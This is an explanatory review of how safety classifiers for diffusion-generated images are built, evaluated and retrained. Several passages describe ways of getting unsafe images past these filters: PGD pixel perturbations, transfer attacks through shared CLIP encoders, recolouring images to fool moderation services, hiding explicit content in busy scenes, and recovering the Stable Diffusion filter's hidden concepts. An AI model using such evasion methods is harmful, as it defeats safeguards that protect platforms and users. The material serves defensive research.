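# Adversarial and augmentation training of unsafe-image classifiers for diffusion model outputs

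## How generated images are checked, and what robustness means

An unsafe-image classifier is a program that estimates whether a picture shows nudity, gore or other material that a policy forbids. Online platforms run these classifiers on the pictures people upload, and developers of image generators run them on the pictures their systems produce. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the user's text remains. A classifier that inspects a generated picture before the user receives it is called an output checker.

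Output checkers often miss images unlike their training data, especially stylised ones, and small deliberate changes to pixel values can change their classifications. Developers try to fix both problems by retraining. Augmentation training uses images altered at random or by fixed rules, for example by blurring, recolouring or changing the style. Adversarial training uses images altered to maximise the current model's error, within a limit on how much each pixel value may change. How much either method helps depends on how the checker works, how it is evaluated, and who can alter the image.

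### From prompt to verdict

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a hosted service that checks each request in several stages. A language model first compares the user's text with the usage policy and refuses requests that break it. A second model, which handles both text and images, then examines the text again along with any picture the user has supplied for editing. If neither check finds a problem, the generator draws the image. The second model inspects the result, and the service shows or withholds it. Only this last inspection is output checking in the sense used here.

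Stable Diffusion, the open generator that Stability AI released in 2022, came with only one filter, which checks finished images and replaces any it classifies as unsafe with a black rectangle. Checks can also run during generation. *InGuard* (2026) describes FlowGuard, a system that inspects half-denoised images and stops an unsafe generation early. The widely deployed classifiers still run at the end, where they need only the generator's output.

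### Four designs

Stable Diffusion's filter had no documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its logic from the public code. It relies on CLIP, a widely used model that maps images and text into one vector space, so that a picture of a dog lands near the words "a dog". The filter turns the finished image *x* into a CLIP vector *e(x)*. The code also holds 17 fixed vectors *c₁ … c₁₇*, each the CLIP embedding of a short text that names a forbidden concept, and each with its own threshold *tᵢ*. The filter blocks the image if, for any *i*,

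$$\cos(e(x), c_i) > t_i$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and falls as they diverge. Three more vectors stand for depictions of children. When an image lies close to one of them, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks more readily.

The developers had published only the vectors, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of candidate words through CLIP and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. All 17 were sexual, so the filter let violence and gore through. It also wrongly blocked 8 of 15 pictures from a harmless prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. Apart from CLIP, the filter consists only of stored vectors and thresholds, so a developer who wants it to learn from new images must either fine-tune CLIP or replace the comparison rule.

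The usual replacement is a small trained layer on top of CLIP's features. The dataset organisation LAION screens its image collections with such a detector, which NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes as a small neural network that takes a CLIP vector and returns a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image safety classifiers, describes two similar classifiers. MultiHeaded adds five linear layers to CLIP, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and its developers trained it on only 800 generated images. Q16 learns two text vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones, and assigns each image to the nearer vector.

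NudeNet does not use CLIP. The version that Qu and colleagues tested is a convolutional network that its developers trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, without building on a large pre-trained model. The current package of the same name, notai.tech's *NudeNet*, is instead an object detector. It draws boxes around 18 classes of face and body part, covered or exposed, and gives each box a score. The user decides which classes count as unsafe. A robustness figure for one version is weak evidence about the other, and papers do not always make clear which version they used.

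The newest design is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), with 4 billion parameters, receives a picture, a written policy and the question whether the picture violates it. The score comes from the log-likelihoods (LL) that the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No":

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

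A higher temperature *T* brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together, and a larger *α* pulls the score towards one half. The operator then picks a threshold for the score. Because the policy is part of the input, the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. With SafeGuard-VL, the model in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), whether a sexual image passes depends on whether the policy allows sexual content. This method is slow and expensive. In 2024 Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, to classify 1,000 images.

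Stable Diffusion's filter, LAION's detector, MultiHeaded and Q16 are all built on CLIP, as is LLaVA, one of the open vision-language models in the same comparison. Anyone can download CLIP, so outsiders have access to much of the network inside many checkers.

### Scores on unaltered images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a checker labels correctly. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three checkers on the same 400 generated images, which two people labelled by hand. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, the MultiHeaded classifier on 73.5% and a hosted moderation service on 89.2%. Stable Diffusion's filter probably scored lower partly because it was never meant to catch gore.

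Accuracy lumps together two errors that cost different people different things. The false positive rate is the share of safe images that the checker blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe images that it lets through. Many papers report instead the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked images that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that the checker blocks, or one minus the false negative rate):

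$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can hide whether a classifier's errors are mostly missed unsafe images or wrongly flagged safe ones. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.533 for Q16 and 0.423 for GPT-4V. But Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4%. GPT-4V had the lower F1 because it also flagged 42.5% of the safe images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. Which classifier is preferable depends on whether a missed image or a wrongly blocked one does more harm.

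The labels are less reliable than scores reported to three decimal places suggest. The three people who labelled *UnsafeBench* reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect). When the *ShieldGemma 2* team relabelled part of the same dataset under Google's policies, the number of violent and dangerous images fell sharply. A gain of a point or two after retraining may not be a real improvement if it is measured on a different set of labels.

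### Scores under attack

Robustness tests alter an image and see whether the checker's label changes. Testers often limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Qu and colleagues used ε = 0.01, about two and a half steps on the usual 255-step scale, which a viewer will hardly notice. The tester then searches for the change within the budget that most increases the checker's error. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error and, after each step, brings the image back within the budget.

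Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the checker still labels correctly. The catch is in the denominator. Qu and colleagues attacked only images that a checker had labelled correctly to begin with, which isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out the checker's ordinary mistakes. Converting to all images takes one multiplication:

$$\text{robust accuracy over all images} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{robust accuracy on initially correct images}$$

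Suppose a checker labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack then flips 200 of those 800 labels. Robust accuracy is 600/800, or 75%, on the initially correct images, but 600/1,000, or 60%, over all images, because the attacker can leave the 200 initial mistakes unchanged. The choice of denominator can change which checker ranks higher. Over all images, a checker with 90% clean accuracy that keeps 60% of its correct labels under attack has 54% robust accuracy, while one with 60% clean accuracy that keeps 80% of them has 48%. Any comparison of a checker before and after retraining has to use the same denominator for both scores.

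Averaging robust accuracy over several attacks can hide large differences between them. In *UnsafeBench*, Stable Diffusion's filter has an average robust accuracy of 0.413 on real-world images across four perturbations. One of these, random noise, changed none of the filter's classifications, while PGD changed all of them.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker wants. On a common set of images it is one minus robust accuracy, but papers often choose different sets. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google and defined the rate for a transformation *T* as

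$$\text{ASR}(T) = \frac{\text{images flagged before } T \text{ and passed after it}}{\text{images flagged before } T}$$

This attack success rate counts only flips from unsafe to safe, whereas *UnsafeBench* also counts safe images that an attack pushes into the unsafe class. It also differs in starting from the service's own first verdict rather than a human label, so a transformation that corrects a false alarm counts as a successful attack. A service that flagged every image, before and after the transformation, would be useless but have an attack success rate of zero. The rate therefore indicates how stable a service's verdicts are, but not how accurate they are. For three fixed recolourings of pornographic images, it ranged from 0.81% to 43.97%, depending on the service and the recolouring.

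### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. For image classifiers, the weights matter most, because the attacker can use them to compute gradients and run PGD. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and has at most query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the returned labels or confidence scores. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. One of NIST's examples is an attacker who knows the feature representation but not the rest of the model. An outsider attacking a private classifier built on public CLIP is in roughly this position.

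An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can use a transfer attack. The attacker alters an image to fool a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then submits it to the target. The attack works if both models make the same mistake, which should be more likely if they share a CLIP encoder.

NIST treats an attacker's control over the data that reaches the model as a separate capability from the attacker's knowledge, and for output checkers, control is the more neglected of the two. Someone who uploads a picture to a social network controls every pixel of it, so if they have found a perturbation that fools the site's classifier, they can add it before uploading.

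A user of a hosted generator can't directly alter an image before it reaches the output checker, because the generator and checker both run on the company's servers. The user can only influence the image by rewording the prompt or supplying an input image for the generator to edit. An input image gives more control than words do, but the generator redraws it, so a fine pattern of pixel changes may not survive into the output. The user also gets less feedback than a moderation service provides. Such a service typically returns categories with scores, while a generator that blocks an image may reveal only that it blocked something.

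Steering with a new prompt can change every pixel by far more than any ε used to limit pixel edits. Robustness to steering and robustness to pixel edits therefore need separate tests. A checker that withstood every perturbation of 0.01 could still fail on an unfamiliar painting style, and a real generator might rarely produce the kind of perturbation that makes a checker collapse under PGD.

Two situations complicate the division. A person who runs Stable Diffusion at home has the weights and the pixels and can also remove the filter, so the filter's robustness hardly matters. And the owner of a generated image that passed the output checker may edit it and then upload it to a platform, where an upload classifier checks it again. The same network can do both jobs, in which case it faces both kinds of attack.

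Most published robustness figures are for the upload case. The *UnsafeBench* attacks are white-box edits of finished images. In a study of about 600,000 queries, Alecci and colleagues also edited finished images, but without using the classifier's weights, a surrogate model or optimisation. Their results describe what a casual uploader could achieve, and a persistent one could presumably do better.

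Tests of steering vary the prompts rather than the pixels. Rando and colleagues found that the filter misses explicit content more often when it is a small part of a busy scene, since the CLIP vector summarises the whole picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a larger trial in which testers wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke forbidden images. In the standard mode, 99.1% of them ended in a safe output. That figure overstates how well the output checker works, because most of the prompts never produced a forbidden image. An automated grader judged 685 of the images to be violations, and the image check caught 598 of those, a recall of 87.3% and a false negative rate of 12.7%. Adding the prompt check raised recall to 96.1%. The prompts are adversarial, as OpenAI says, but the testers did not perturb any pixels, so the 87.3% is a recall on hard examples and is not comparable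 to robust accuracy under PGD.

The question is how much robustness retraining adds, against which attackers, and how much it reduces accuracy on clean images. One view is that varied data is enough, and that training on generated, stylised and augmented images will make a checker both more accurate and harder to fool. A second view is that random variation almost never includes the particular change an attacker would choose, so training must also include worst-case perturbations. The sceptical view is that either kind of retraining may reduce errors but does not make the checker a security boundary, meaning a barrier that reliably stops a determined attacker.

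## The case for training on varied generated images

The case for varied data rests on the claim that output checkers fail mainly because generated images differ from the photographs the checkers learned from. A checker trained on few paintings of violence and almost no pictures arranged in grids is likely to make errors on such pictures, and the remedy is to add more of them to the training set.

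The argument extends to people who try to get forbidden images out of a hosted generator. They can only obtain images that the generator can produce, and the developer owns the generator, so it can write thousands of difficult prompts, label the resulting images and train the classifier on them before any user finds the gap. The argument is weaker for platforms that check uploads, because the user controls every pixel of an uploaded image.

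### Generated images as unfamiliar data

The main evidence comes from UnsafeBench. To build it, Qu and colleagues searched two image collections with 158 keywords, covering 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's policy for its DALL·E generator. They took 5,815 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and 7,117 from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two annotators labelled each picture, and a third joined in where they disagreed. After the team removed 2,786 pictures that were too unclear to judge, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

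The table gives F1 scores on sexual content. It includes three vision-language models not trained specifically as safety classifiers: GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

| Classifier | Training images | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | none beyond CLIP's own | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector (NSFW_Detector) | web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
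| NudeNet | real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 800 generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| InstructBLIP | general image and text data | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | unpublished | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA | general image and text data | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The first four rows fit the diagnosis well. The three checkers trained without generated images do worse on generated images than on real ones, and the one trained with them does better. Results for violent content are similar. Q16, which was trained on real images, falls from 0.693 to 0.612, while MultiHeaded rises from 0.247 to 0.533.

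LLaVA's score rises by more than MultiHeaded's, which is harder to explain because LLaVA had no special training on unsafe generated images. The two collections probably differ in subject matter and difficulty as well as in origin, and F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images in a test set. Some of each gap may therefore be unrelated to how the images were made.

To find out why the classifiers failed, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their CLIP vectors and looked at a typical picture from each group. Artistic styles and grids of four or nine small pictures kept appearing among the generated ones. To test both features, the team took 40 realistic unsafe images, half sexual and half violent, that the relevant classifiers had labelled correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and made versions in 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4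 grids. After they discarded cases where the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variants remained.

The accuracy of NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid larger. However, each score is based on only a few images, at most 17, so a single image changes it by about six percentage points or more. The team had also chosen originals that the classifiers got right, so accuracy could only go down, which makes the decline with increasing strength better evidence than the drop from the originals.

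Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind on ordinary object classifiers, which name the object in a picture and do not judge its safety. They trained small add-ons for Stable Diffusion, called LoRA adapters, that strengthen a style or a weather effect gradually while leaving the scene's structure mostly intact. The benchmark has 192,168 images and 14 such effects, including cartoon, painting, tattoo and snow. For each image *X* of class *c*, the team recorded the failure point of a classifier *f*, the smallest strength *s* at which it gives the wrong label:

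$$s^{*} = \min\{\, s : f(X(s)) \neq c \,\}$$

Failures accumulated gradually across the more than 40 classifiers under snow, but most failures under the cartoon style came abruptly at about the same strength, possibly because the classifiers switched to the label "comic book". Even the ranking of the models changed with strength in the painting style. A checker that handles light restyling may therefore do badly on heavy restyling, and a test at only one strength would miss this.

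CNS-Bench also offers more direct support for retraining. When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a standard network on their varied generated images, its performance improved by more than 10% on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of everyday objects, none made by the generator. It is unclear whether the same holds for nudity or gore, because a safety label depends on a policy as well as on the object shown.

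### Training on random alterations

Developers can also create variety by altering the images they already have. Ordinary training looks for network weights *θ* that minimise the average loss *L*, a measure of error, over training images *x* with labels *y*. Augmentation training minimises the loss over randomly altered versions of those images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim \mathcal{A}}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta}(T(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

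Here *D* is the training data, *T* is one alteration, and 𝒜 is the set from which the program draws it. At each step, the program takes a batch of images, draws a new random alteration for each, computes the loss against the original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The two expectations (𝔼) mean that training reduces the average loss over the set, so a damaging alteration that rarely comes up has little influence on the result.

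The simplest augmentations flip, rotate or crop the image, or shift its brightness, contrast or hue. Others add noise, blur the image or recompress it as a JPEG. These changes imitate what happens to pictures as people edit, resize and share them.

Some standard augmentations work poorly for safety classification. A random crop can remove the only explicit part of an image and leave a harmless image labeled "unsafe". CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and blends their labels. An image with explicit content in one corner would then be labeled partly unsafe, though most policies would forbid it outright.

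Chaining many alterations gives more variety but can soon make a picture unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, deal with this by blending several short chains with the original. For each image, their method

1. builds three chains, each of one to three random operations such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours;
2. applies each chain to the original and averages the three results with random weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* that add up to one;
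3. blends that average with the original, using another random weight *m* between 0 and 1.

The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The method makes two such versions of every image and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's predictions for them and for the original disagree. If *p₀*, *p₁* and *p₂* are the three sets of predicted probabilities and *M* is their average, the penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

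$$JS = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(KL(p_0\|M) + KL(p_1\|M) + KL(p_2\|M)\big)$$

where *KL* measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. It teaches the network that the alteration should make no difference, which the label alone teaches less directly.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small object photographs with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. They kept these out of training because networks often memorise the distortions they are trained on. Across four network designs, the method cut average error from 29.0% to 12.5%, while adversarial training cut it only to 27.2%. Random variety worked far better than worst-case pixel changes, at least for ordinary image damage.

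None of these operations turns a photograph into a painting. Style transfer does, and one fast version of it, AdaIN, works on the internal features of a neural network. An encoder converts a content image and a style image into features *c* and *s*. The method then gives the content features the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the style features:

$$\text{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

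A decoder turns the result back into a picture that keeps most of the original's shapes but takes its colours and textures from the painting. A network trained on such pictures therefore has to rely more on shape. This should matter for nudity detection, where early programs simply measured how much of a picture was skin-coloured.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, used AdaIN to restyle diffusion-generated training images in the styles of 1,000 paintings. Together with simpler alterations, this gave 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Restyling also made the training images less realistic as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means closer to real images. On the 100-class version of the dataset, the distance was 3.32 without restyling, but accuracy and robustness peaked when the team restyled 40% to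 50% of the generated images, at distances between 9.55 and 13.06. Training images apparently don't have to look real to be useful. If that carries over to safety classifiers, developers don't need perfect imitations of every style to train them.

Diffusion models can restyle pictures too, as in the oil-painting test and CNS-Bench. They offer a wider range of styles than AdaIN, but they redraw the picture and can change what it shows.

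### Does the label still hold?

Augmentation training gives each altered image the original's label, so an alteration that changes the correct label puts an error into the training data. Qu and colleagues screened their oil paintings by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred images but not for a million.

Automatic checks usually rely on another model. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) describes a collection of restyled images in which each style has a fidelity score, calculated as a classifier's accuracy on the restyled images divided by its accuracy on the originals, averaged over several experiments. Every style in the final collection scored above 0.8. Dünkel and colleagues compared each image with a text description in two similarity tests and with the unaltered image in two more, and discarded any image that failed at least two of the four. This caught 88% of the images that no longer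 showed the right object and discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP caught 90% but discarded 36% of the good ones.

Those discarded pictures matter because a filter tends to reject images that its own model has difficulty classifying. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), which compares methods for training on generated images, reports that filtering did not always help. When real data were scarce, a filter that used the base model's own predictions often removed unusual but valid examples. This is a serious problem for an output checker because, if the old checker screens the training data for the new one, the stylised pictures that the old one misses may never be included.

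Checking that the object survives is also not enough. A plush-toy version of a stabbing still shows a stabbing, but few people would call it gore. For nudity, researchers disagree about whether a change of style changes the label. Qu and colleagues judged images by content and intention, whatever the artistic form, but acknowledged that the question is unsettled. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, counted all artistic nudity as safe. A developer who restyles explicit photographs as paintings and keeps the label "unsafe" has adopted the first view, and may end up with a checker that blocks more art.

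Riccio and colleagues tested three nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of them. The team then fine-tuned all three on nudes from the online art collection WikiArt and on pornography from Reddit. Accuracy rose above 95% on new images from the same two sources. After fine-tuning, each classifier passed roughly 60% of the censored artworks as safe. The share passed by the most permissive classifier fell from 78.5% to 57.9%.

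Riccio and colleagues conclude that the image alone may not contain enough information to separate art from pornography. A supporter of varied data could answer that the training set was too narrow, since 67% of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings and WikiArt represents those poorly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the classifiers did not learn a general concept of art from a few thousand added artworks, and their high scores on images from the training sources hid this failure.

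### Three training recipes

To build PerspectiveVision, Qu and colleagues retrained LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench and kept the rest for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each training example combines an image, a list of forbidden categories and the correct answer. They shuffled the lists and left out random categories. They also paired some unsafe images with lists that did not forbid their content, and changed the answer to "safe". This trains the model to classify images by the list it is given instead of by one fixed rule.

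PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844 on the held-out part of UnsafeBench, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On five outside datasets, Qu and colleagues report an average of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V. The plain means of the five scores they list are lower, at 0.815 and 0.789, but PerspectiveVision still comes first.

Even the corrected average overstates the models' performance, because three of the five datasets, as the team describes them, contain only pornographic, self-harm or violent images. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. PerspectiveVision scored between 0.908 and 0.986 on those three, but 0.557 on a dataset of morally positive and negative photographs and 0.675 on MultiHeaded's generated training images.

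The 0.675 score is the result most relevant to the case for generated data. It beats GPT-4V's 0.577, and Qu and colleagues credit the generated images in the training set. However, they did not test this claim by training a second version on real images alone. The data cannot be the whole explanation, because a CLIP classifier they trained on the same data by a different method scored only 0.500. Fine-tuning also raised robust accuracy under small pixel changes even though the training set contained no perturbed images, and this counts in favour of varied data.

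A checker can also do well on generated images after training on web images. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) took its training images from LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of web images. A classifier first picked out possibly harmful images, and the team kept only those that four vision-language models all assigned to the same harmful category. The trained model reached 91.3% accuracy on a test set of 2,213 generated and 650 real images, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o. The paper doesn't report separate scores for generated and real images, and its base model may already have been trained on generated ones. Still, the result suggests that broad coverage and a capable base model matter more than whether the training images are generated, which fits the case for variety but weakens the case for generated images in particular.

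To vary its training images systematically, Google's *ShieldGemma 2* team first had a generator build nested lists of topics, social contexts, regions, demographic groups and image styles for each policy. The generator combined entries from these lists into prompts, such as one for a violent market scene in a pointillist style, and Google's Imagen models generated about 10,000 images per policy. The team added 120,000 web images whose captions a text classifier had marked as possibly unsafe. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training images according to the written policies, so if it consistently misapplied a policy, the classifier would learn the same error.

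The recipe also includes what the team calls borderline adversarial data. The team generated these images from prompts on which ShieldGemma 1, an earlier text classifier, disagreed with a larger Gemini-based judge. "Adversarial" here means difficult to classify, and this is not adversarial training because no step perturbs pixels.

Unlike Qu and colleagues, the team did train a version without the special data. The comparison used about 500 generated images per policy:

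| Policy | F1 without borderline data | F1 with borderline data |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Dangerous content | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| Violence and gore | 82.3% | 85.0% |

Detection of sexual content did not improve overall, as precision rose but recall fell. The improvement on violence was useful but small. The published precision and recall imply about ten fewer false alarms and roughly one more correct detection, on a test of only 500 images.

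The test images also came from the same kind of pipeline as the training images. On sexual images from UnsafeBench, relabelled under Google's policy, ShieldGemma 2 scored an F1 of 64.2%, compared with 57.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 50.4% for Gemma 3, the model ShieldGemma 2 is built on. The two test sets differ in more than their origin, so the fall from 88.6% can't be attributed entirely to poor generalization. But it suggests that a developer's own generator covers a narrower range of images than its list of styles would imply. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* also warns that the training and evaluation data might not represent real-world use.

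Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, used the largest dataset, with one million pairs of prompts and images, half safe and half unsafe. Their classifier encodes the prompt and the image with CLIP, then uses cross-attention, which weighs parts of the image according to the text. A hosted generator could use such a classifier because it has the user's prompt, but an upload filter usually has only the image.

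The safe half of the data consists of 400,000 existing diffusion images and 100,000 photographs, while almost all the unsafe images came from two fast versions of the generator SDXL. The classifier could therefore have reduced its training error partly by recognising which generator had made an image, and the dataset's size of a million images would not correct that.

Muneer and Woo measured attack success rates (%) with one and with four prompts per attack. The comparison column is for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter.

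| Attack | What it alters | New defence, one / four prompts | Built-in filter, one / four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | text | 2.34 / 3.38 | 3.30 / 6.31 |
| Greedy | text | 1.13 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 1.92 |
| Genetic | text | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.75 / 2.08 |
| QF-PGD | text | 0.31 / 2.29 | 0.51 / 1.63 |
| MMA-Diffusion | text and image | 2.22 / 3.78 | 54.20 / 80.40 |

The new defence's large gain is against MMA-Diffusion. The other attacks rarely succeeded against either defence, and in two cases the new defence did worse. The greedy and genetic attacks also had lower success rates with four prompts than with one, which is puzzling because extra prompts should not lower the rate if an attack succeeds when any one of its prompts works.

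Muneer and Woo's use of "adversarial" is ambiguous. They define an adversarial image as a generated image plus a small pixel perturbation whose size stays below a limit, ε, but they give no value for ε. They introduce the formula with a sentence about adversarial prompts that mislead the generator into drawing an altered picture, and they used MMA-Diffusion to produce both prompts and images. The training set probably contains some pixel-perturbed images, but not many, since perturbed pairs of every kind number 20,000, or 2% of the data.

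The evaluation mostly concerns prompts. Four of the five attacks change only text, and Muneer and Woo generated the test images from prompts. They describe no attack that uses the new classifier's gradients. The low success rates are therefore evidence that the classifier resists known hostile prompts, but they cannot be used to calculate its robust accuracy for pixel changes of a given size.

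## The case for training on worst-case perturbations

Augmentation training lowers a checker's average error over random changes, but someone who wants an explicit picture to pass will search for a change that works. A checker that handles 99.9% of possible changes correctly can still fail every time if the attacker finds one of the rest. On this view, training has to run the same search. At every step, the program should find the change that most increases the current model's error and train the model on the altered picture.

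The argument is strongest for platforms that check uploads. It also requires a limit on the allowed changes, nearly always a perturbation budget ε. An attacker who could change every pixel value by more than half its range could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

A very simple classifier shows how much the worst change differs from a typical one. Suppose it multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and calls the image unsafe if the total is positive. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for CLIP, has 150,528 values. Let every weight be +0.001 or −0.001, and let the attacker change each value by at most 4/255. The most damaging change moves every value by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the score, so all the small effects add up:

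$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \tfrac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528 \approx 2.36$$

If a coin toss decides the direction for each value instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \tfrac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.006$$

The worst-case perturbation shifts the classifier's score about 388 times as much as typical random noise does, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. If an image has a score of 1.2, the logistic function gives it a 77% probability of being unsafe. Random noise typically moves that probability by a tenth of a percentage point, while the worst-case perturbation lowers it to 24%. Drawing more random samples hardly helps, because the largest score shift among a million of them would be only about 0.03.

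Neural networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the example describes them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. It also introduced a one-step version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along this direction than along random ones, which contradicts the 2014 explanation. The example is still a fair guide to the way many tiny changes can add up.

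Unsafe-image classifiers also withstand random changes better than adversarially chosen ones. The Stable Diffusion filter's results in UnsafeBench were one example, and NudeNet is another. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), NudeNet's average confidence on generated images fell only from 0.77 to 0.68 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and to 0.51 when the noise was twice as strong. Yet Qu and colleagues found NudeNet the least robust of the conventional classifiers they attacked with a budget of 0.01, with an average robust accuracy of about 0.29. The two studies may have used different versions of NudeNet, and one measured confidence while the other measured accuracy, so only the broad contrast is informative.

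All of these models had ordinary training, so their results don't show whether noise is useful as training data. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, using CIFAR-10, the undamaged version of CIFAR-10-C. A network trained to give stable predictions under Gaussian noise reached 94.64% clean accuracy, but a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255 cut its accuracy to 0.15%. A network trained on worst-case perturbations had 87.30% clean accuracy and kept 47.04% accuracy under the same attack.

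This is strong evidence against training on Gaussian noise, but weaker evidence against varied training data in general. Gaussian noise is about the narrowest augmentation there is, and PerspectiveVision became more robust without any perturbed training images.

### One step of adversarial training

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They choose the network weights *θ* to solve

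$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *δ* is the perturbation, and ‖*δ*‖∞ is the largest change it makes to any pixel value. Inside the brackets, a maximum over all allowed changes replaces augmentation training's average over random ones. The inner problem is an attack on the current network, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images.

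Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of labelled images, a training step goes as follows:

1. **Start.** Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
2. **Gradient.** Compute how the loss would change with each pixel value, holding the network's weights fixed.
3. **Step.** Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss.
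4. **Projection.** Return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid range for an image.
5. **Repeat** the gradient, step and projection several times.
6. **Weight update.** Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and kept each pixel value within 8 of its original, on a scale of 0 to 255. The random start might move a pixel value from 100 to 103. If higher values keep increasing the loss, the next three steps raise it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. For an unsafe-image classifier, the same process searches for a faint pattern that makes an explicit picture seem safe, or a safe one seem explicit, and then trains the classifier to label the altered picture correctly.

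Searching for worst-case perturbations adds a lot of computation to training. Seven attack steps and a weight update take eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that training typically takes more than ten times as long.

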